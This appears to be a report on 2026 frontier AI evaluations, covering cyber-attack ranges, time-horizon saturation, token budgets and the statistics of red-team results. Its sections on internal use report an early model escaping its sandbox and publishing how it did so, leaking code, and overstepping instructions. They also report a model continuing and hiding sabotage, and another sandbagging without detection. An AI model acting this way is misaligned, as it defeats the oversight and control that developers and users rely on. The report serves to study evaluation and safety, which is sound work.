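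The assessment covered only cybersecurity. The institutes ran a limited selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They estimated the model's ability score from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Even that margin may be too narrow if skill at developing attacks is a poor guide to other hacking skills.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same test, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the conditions or scoring may have changed. The detailed results were more informative than the ability score. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

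The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the whole attack once. The simulated network had no active defenders, but the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

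## Claude Mythos Preview: when a model passes the hardest tests available

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, three months before Kimi K3 did. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but, instead of offering it to the public, gave it to about 50 companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. By early May, the model had reached the limit of what AISI and METR could measure with their existing tasks.

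### AISI's first results

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four difficulty levels. Before April 2025, no model had completed an expert-level task. Mythos Preview succeeded on tasks at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later attempted, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

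Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the industrial equipment, so the failure shows little about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, and it later concluded the same about Kimi K3. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools. The tests also did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, so the model could try noisy methods that might get a real intruder thrown out. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results also depended on a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was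 still improving at that limit.

### A stronger checkpoint under the same name

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint did better on both ranges.

| Full attacks completed | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
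| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints had been equally capable, a gap of three or more on The Last Ones would still have occurred about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that range before.

Anthropic's partners had received the newer checkpoint on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's April results therefore came from a weaker model than the one companies were already using. A regulator that had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" based on those results would have approved a model with capabilities that the tested version lacked.

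The shared name also confused comparisons with other models. At the end of April, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models performed similarly. That was fair for the early checkpoint, but Epoch AI found that the newer one was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

### How the measuring range ran out

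AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI sets the rate at 80% and calculates the horizon from a suite of narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Only six of the tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

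AISI keeps that limit although it understates what models can do. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit also keeps results comparable with those of older models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the faster trend, but AISI could not tell by how much.

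METR had the same problem with a broader set of software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to attempt it, and runs a model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The formula resembles the one CAISI uses for its ability scores, except that human working time sets the difficulty of each task.

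METR estimated that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR had to find the point where success falls to 50% by extending the curve into a range with almost no tasks.

A simplified example shows how unstable this makes the estimate. Suppose a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks, and an evaluator draws the curve through that point and the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks:

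| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 19 hours |
| 80% | 51 hours |
| 90% | 3,600 hours |

METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a ten-percentage-point difference is about three tasks. METR fits its curve to all 228 tasks, so its estimate is steadier than in this example, but the last part of the curve still depends on very few results. On 8 May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also pointed out that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. However, METR might not be able to say how large the difference was.

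The times people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off by as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so METR's data are better evidence of the pace of progress than of the length of task a particular model can handle.

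To keep its tests difficult for new models, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Long tasks are slow to add because someone has to complete them to establish how long they take. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and had only a few timings for the six longest.

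### What evaluators use now

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

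The horizon has kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The open-ended tasks give METR more room to measure improvement, but people have to judge the results, which makes scoring slower and more subjective.

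Replacements from the AI Security Institute (AISI) have taken longer to appear. In April, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, security software on each computer and a simulated response to intrusions. In July, it noted that its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. When it tested Kimi K3 that month, it used The Last Ones again, alongside ExploitBench. Its list of posts up to late October includes no announcement of a defended range. Its September simulations with GPT-6 Astra measured whether the model would attack without permission, not how well it could attack a defended network.

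The most detailed results on the hacking ability of this autumn's models come from OpenAI and a company it worked with. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because models had saturated them, and adopted four public ones. Astra scored 100% on one of the four, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated that score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different flaw it recalled from the following year.

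OpenAI therefore built its own version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

OpenAI and its outside testers have also begun to use real products as test targets:

- OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release.
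- Irregular, an AI security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.
- On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of long simulated attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time. Epoch AI lists 29% for Mythos Preview.

Tests on real products leave room for better models to score higher and, when the flaws are unknown, have no answers to leak. The unsolved problems that Epoch AI now uses in mathematics have the same advantages. Both also have the same weakness, because if a model finds nothing, the evaluator cannot tell whether it missed something or there was nothing within reach. Outsiders can't quickly check the results of the product tests, because OpenAI withholds the products' names until their makers have had time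 to repair them. A hardened browser is also easier to attack in one respect than a company network with staff watching for intruders, since nobody interrupts the attack.

### How Anthropic decided to restrict the model

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The announcement described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Standard tests could not measure the size of this leap because Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two of the best-known ones, Cybench and CyberGym. Anthropic learned more from its work with real software, where the model found subtle flaws that had survived for years in heavily tested programs. It also often built attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target, which earlier models had rarely managed.

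It is less clear what part AISI's findings played in Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. AISI describes its work as pre-deployment testing, but its report appeared after Anthropic had announced the restriction. The review was also advisory.

Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start, so it offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits for the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's work on attacking and testing models for the programme, argued that other developers might soon release equally capable models without restrictions. He expected Mythos Preview to look "quite dumb" beside newer models within a year.

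Commercial motives may have contributed to the restriction. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that some critics dismissed it as a publicity move. Anthropic had said the model could cost five times as much as one of its Opus models, which would have limited demand anyway. Neither point shows that safety was a pretext, but outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

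Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos on AISI's tests but, unlike Mythos, was already available to anyone. AISI's results alone therefore did not determine whether a developer restricted its model. The US government also began testing Mythos Preview, and an executive order followed.

When tests reach their limit, developers have to rely more on judgement. This had already happened when Anthropic assessed whether its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Staff who use a model every day may notice strengths that a test misses, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and nobody outside can repeat the survey.

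### Was the capability overstated?

Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests, and that its general release caused no catastrophe. They also argue that older and cheaper models could already find many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. For exploitation, it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to the one behind CAISI's ability scores. On this index, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but there were also large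 gaps between the two models on newer tests that neither had saturated. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation.

The index has weaknesses. It includes tests that developers ran on their own models, and Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on some benchmarks. For one benchmark, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws could lead to a full break-in, although other plausible figures hardly changed the results. Epoch AI also left out the Cooling Tower result because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

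The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the launch of Project Glasswing, but the programme also paid for extensive searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

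A better comparison would hold the budget fixed. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, came closer to doing so. The Decoder reports that XBOW's ten experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW's chart puts Mythos Preview's odds of finding a flaw at about 11 to 1, compared with 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. These odds equal about 92% and 88%, a smaller difference than the chart suggests. After accounting for cost, XBOW often got equal or better results by giving GPT-5.5 more time.

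The sceptics' best example came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. If few flaws remained, even a much better model could not have found many more. The result is good evidence that earlier tools were already effective, but it only weakly indicates how much better Mythos Preview was.

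Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was probably comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. Epoch AI saw a clearer advantage over those models in Mythos Preview's fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. This could make a large practical difference, since people have to check the flaws a model reports. Mythos Preview could often confirm that a flaw was real by building a working attack.

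The sceptics were therefore partly right about finding flaws, and right that AISI's ranges were easier than real targets. They were less convincing about exploitation, because much of the apparent tie with GPT-5.5 came from testing the early checkpoint and using saturated benchmarks.

### Testing before internal use

Restricting the release did not limit what the model could do inside Anthropic. Developers let their staff use new models as agents before customers get them, and some models never go on sale. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

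For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent. The review looked for signs that the model might act against its users' intentions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to test long tasks on networked computers in so short a time. By comparison, METR's time-horizon tests take at least one to two weeks.

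One early version of the model escaped from a restricted environment and then explained on public websites how it had done so. In other cases, the model published internal code against its user's wishes, or shut down more computing jobs than it had been told to. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and that the final model was greatly improved. But Anthropic's staff had been working with those earlier versions, so a review of the final model alone would have come too late to prevent the incidents.

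A longer review might still miss such behaviour. In Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. AISI also checked whether the model would sabotage research. It did not start any sabotage on its own, but when AISI placed it in the middle of a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and mostly tried to hide what it was doing.

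Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since monitoring found what the review had missed. However, monitoring may detect an action only after the model has taken it.

Outside evaluators have started to examine internal use as well. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The exercise was a pilot, and the companies could use the models without it.

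OpenAI has gone further by requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before its staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. But it also found that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, so a pass is not conclusive.

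In November 2026, OpenAI made this kind of review a general rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The first review still comes after researchers have trained the model and begun to work with it, so until then OpenAI has to rely on isolating the model and monitoring its actions.

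## UK computing-budget experiments: why failing a test does not prove inability

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far larger token budgets on seven tests to measure how much the limits matter. On four of the tests, scores rose well above those reached with the usual budgets.

### How AISI varied the budget

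AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes an experiment the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Each organisation gave some of its private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added compaction, which summarises the earlier parts of a long attempt so that the model can keep track of it.

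All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate AISI measured by about the same number of percentage points. Models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple harness and made ten attempts at each task. In each attempt, the model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In five of the attempts, it was told after each answer whether it was right, while in the other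 five it got only an acknowledgement.

| Test | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
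| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The team also analysed AISI's results from 71 hacking challenges and The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The gains in software engineering were small because the usual budgets for those tasks were already large enough to provide most of the benefit, not because the tasks need little computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems, some of which may have been in newer models' training data.

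On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models reached their plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The models giving medical advice in this test had no tools and no patient to observe. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the AI judge may have been unable to recognise better answers.

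Even on HealthBench, when the evaluators divided one long attempt into ten short ones with the same total token budget, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt reached the median score rose from 50% to 78%. A plateau in one long attempt therefore does not rule out gains from trying again.

### Capability as a curve

These results led AISI to treat capability as a curve instead of a single score. For a budget of B tokens, the height of the curve is:

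S(B) = attempts that solve their task within B tokens / all attempts

The measured success rate can never fall as the token budget grows, because an attempt that succeeds within 10 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens counts any attempt that would have succeeded later as a failure. If the success rate is still rising at that point, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the same harness. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold.

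The curve can also make a model look more useful than it is. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. This matters little in hacking, where the user can see whether an attack has worked, but more in fields where the user can't quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one.

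### Why a cap affects long tasks first

Long tasks generally take more tokens. AISI compared the time people need for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 60 times as many tokens if a = 1, and about 18 times as many if a = 0.7. AISI also gives rough examples: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These imply a steeper rise than the formula, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

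Suppose a model needs two million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop it partway through any task longer than an hour and a quarter, however capable it is. In practice, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A token cap therefore distorts time horizons in particular. AISI estimated the frontier's 80% time horizon at about 2 hours with its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress at the frontier also seemed faster at the higher budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. If the same correction applied to AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon would double about every three months.

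The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert about 12 hours.

### What can improve after a test

Users can give a model more tokens than the evaluators did. They can also build a better harness, train the model further if they have access to its weights, or wait for computing to become cheaper.

Small changes to a harness can greatly affect a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 without it. A user who connects a model to a reliable checker may therefore get much better results than an evaluator who does not.

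These gains vary between models. Newer models generally benefited less from dividing their budget among several attempts, and on FrontierMath, three of them did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A harness that worked well for last year's models may therefore limit the performance of newer ones.

Outsiders find it harder to measure the effect of further training because they need access to successive checkpoints. Only one of the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which gives some idea of how much can change between versions.

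If the price of tokens falls to a tenth, a user can buy ten times as many for the same money. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens raised scores by nearly 12 points. Even with a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average, and never more than $60.

### What repeated failure can rule out

A model may fail a task that it sometimes solves. Suppose it has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

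p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true success rate were above this bound, the model would fail every attempt less than one time in 20. Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper bound of 26%. (The approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n.) Ten attempts can miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about a third of the time.

A user may make many more attempts than the evaluator. If the true rate is at the upper bound, a user with m attempts succeeds at least once with this probability:

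1 − (1 − p)^m = 1 − 0.05^(m/n)

| Attempts by the evaluator, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a user with 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The table gives the worst case consistent with the failures, not an estimate of what the model can do, since a model with no chance of solving the task would produce the same results. But to rule out a success rate that matters to a persistent user, an evaluator has to make many more attempts than the user will. At $10 each, 299 attempts at one task cost about $3,000. Repeating this for all 71 of AISI's hacking challenges would cost about $212,000.

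Repeating a test does not make up for a low token limit. If the shortest solution to a task takes 30 million tokens, a model limited to 10 million will fail all 1,000 of 1,000 attempts. The upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate is correct for that limit, but not for a higher one.

### Rare harms and the assumptions behind the numbers

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The paper, from July 2026, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and that a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

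- The trials are approximately independent and have the same chance of producing harm.
- The rule for deciding what counts as harmful stays the same. A stricter rule would count more outputs and so give a higher rate.
- The test prompts resemble what people will send the model in real use.
- The model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

Independence often fails because test writers produce many variations on a few ideas. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

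effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in each group of variations, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 3%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide because the formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a test finds nothing.

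An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has also made only one independent attempt. A second attempt would be independent only if the expert started again without using anything learned from the first.

The assumption about real use is difficult to check. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled the queries. But the queries came mainly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

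Despite these problems, Kaur argues that clean results can be strong evidence about common harms. If an evaluator is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts with no harmful output shift the odds about 14-fold towards the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. One harmful output would then be slightly stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the higher rate.

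How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur calculates that the evaluator would then need 915 trials without harm when the harm rate in question is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 questions. Even 100,000 trials would have a 37% chance of missing a harm that occurs, on average, once in 100,000 trials.

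These calculations concern how often a model does something under given conditions, not whether it could do it under any conditions. Kaur finds that clean results give almost no evidence about the latter. One reproducible success shows that the model can do it, but when the model fails, a better method might still have worked.

### The argument that a model is safe because it is unable

Developers and evaluators nevertheless use failed tests to argue that a model is safe. If it cannot do something harmful, it will not do it, whatever its users want and however badly its safeguards work. In outline, the argument has four steps:

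1. Causing a particular catastrophe would require certain abilities.
2. If the model had those abilities, it would pass certain tests.
3. It fails those tests.
4. Its abilities will not improve enough to matter before the next assessment.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's intentions. A tiny budget, a poor harness or deliberate underperformance can each make step 2 false. With too few attempts, a model that sometimes succeeds can appear to meet step 3. Cheaper computing and further training put step 4 in doubt.

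Saturation is a more basic problem, because a model that passes the available tests no longer meets step 3. The model may still be unable to cause a catastrophe, since the tests are usually easier than causing one, but the evaluator needs other evidence to show this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated. The company still rated the risk low, but according to the commentary it seemed less sure of that rating than before.

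### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes inability as one part of its case on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or users. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and makes other claims about their training and the monitoring of their work. Among the report's limitations, it acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

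In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic said. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

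Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing. After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If so, the safeguards offered less protection against a mistaken judgement about capabilities.

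METR had used similar reasoning before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capability as one reason for agreeing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk. METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that the company's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence indicated that the model was not capable enough.

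In a review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. Public use provides far more attempts than any test, under real conditions, so it avoids some of the problems with small samples. But nobody scores most of those attempts, so harm can go unnoticed. The evidence also comes too late to inform the original release.

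By November, limited capability was less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more private information than the October review. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. But they suggest that Anthropic may not be able to argue for long that its next models pose little risk because they lack the necessary capabilities.

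Evaluators also struggle to predict how long the argument will hold. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development. An evaluator who accepts this could still conclude that a particular checkpoint is too weak to cause a catastrophe today, but would have little basis for concluding the same about its successors.

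### When a failure is informative

Some failures are still informative despite these objections. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops helping a model solve new tasks. If a model still fails with a budget well above that point, a lack of tokens is an unlikely explanation. AISI now tests models at several budgets to tell a weak model from one that had too few tokens.

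McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of whether a curve had flattened. They took the increase in the score over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The UK researchers treated a rate below one percentage point as a plateau, meaning the score rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. This is a demanding standard for a small test. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, one success is worth 0.28 points, so the curve would count as flat with one extra success after the last doubling but as rising with two. An evaluator therefore needs many attempts near the top of the budget to be sure a curve has flattened.

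How an attempt ends can also indicate whether a larger token budget would help. When models got no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 8% because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens. More tokens alone would probably have helped less on SWE-Bench Pro than on TerminalBench, although a harness that pushed the model towards a new approach might have helped.

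Evaluators can also check whether their method can detect the ability at all by trying it on a model known to have it, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once on a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A standard set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%.

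The Last Ones is a partial example. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack, so the task is possible with AISI's tools and budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before its 100 million tokens ran out, which is fairly good evidence that it lacked the ability at the time. The check would be less useful if the new model needed a different harness or was deliberately underperforming.

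Failures can also help estimate the minimum cost of succeeding. Irregular uses cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 299 attempts at $10 each all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, so a success would probably cost more than $1,000 on average. That may be reassuring if the attack would earn a criminal $100, but not if it would earn $1 million. The cost per success also falls as computing gets cheaper.

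An evaluator can allow for the remaining uncertainty by leaving a safety margin. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once it can carry out 40-hour attacks, but can test with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon rose sevenfold when the budget rose to 50 million, so the evaluator should become concerned at a measured horizon of about six hours. If the result must also cover models released over the next six months, and horizons double every 4.7 months, the threshold falls to about 2.4 hours.

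AISI's estimate for the frontier at that budget was already about two hours. The margin would have to be even wider to allow for better harnesses. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a sevenfold allowance could soon be too small. But a wide margin would restrict some models that pose no danger. Testing at larger budgets would allow a narrower margin, and AISI is working on ways to predict those results from runs with smaller budgets.

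## GPT-5.6 Sol: when a model breaks the rules of its test

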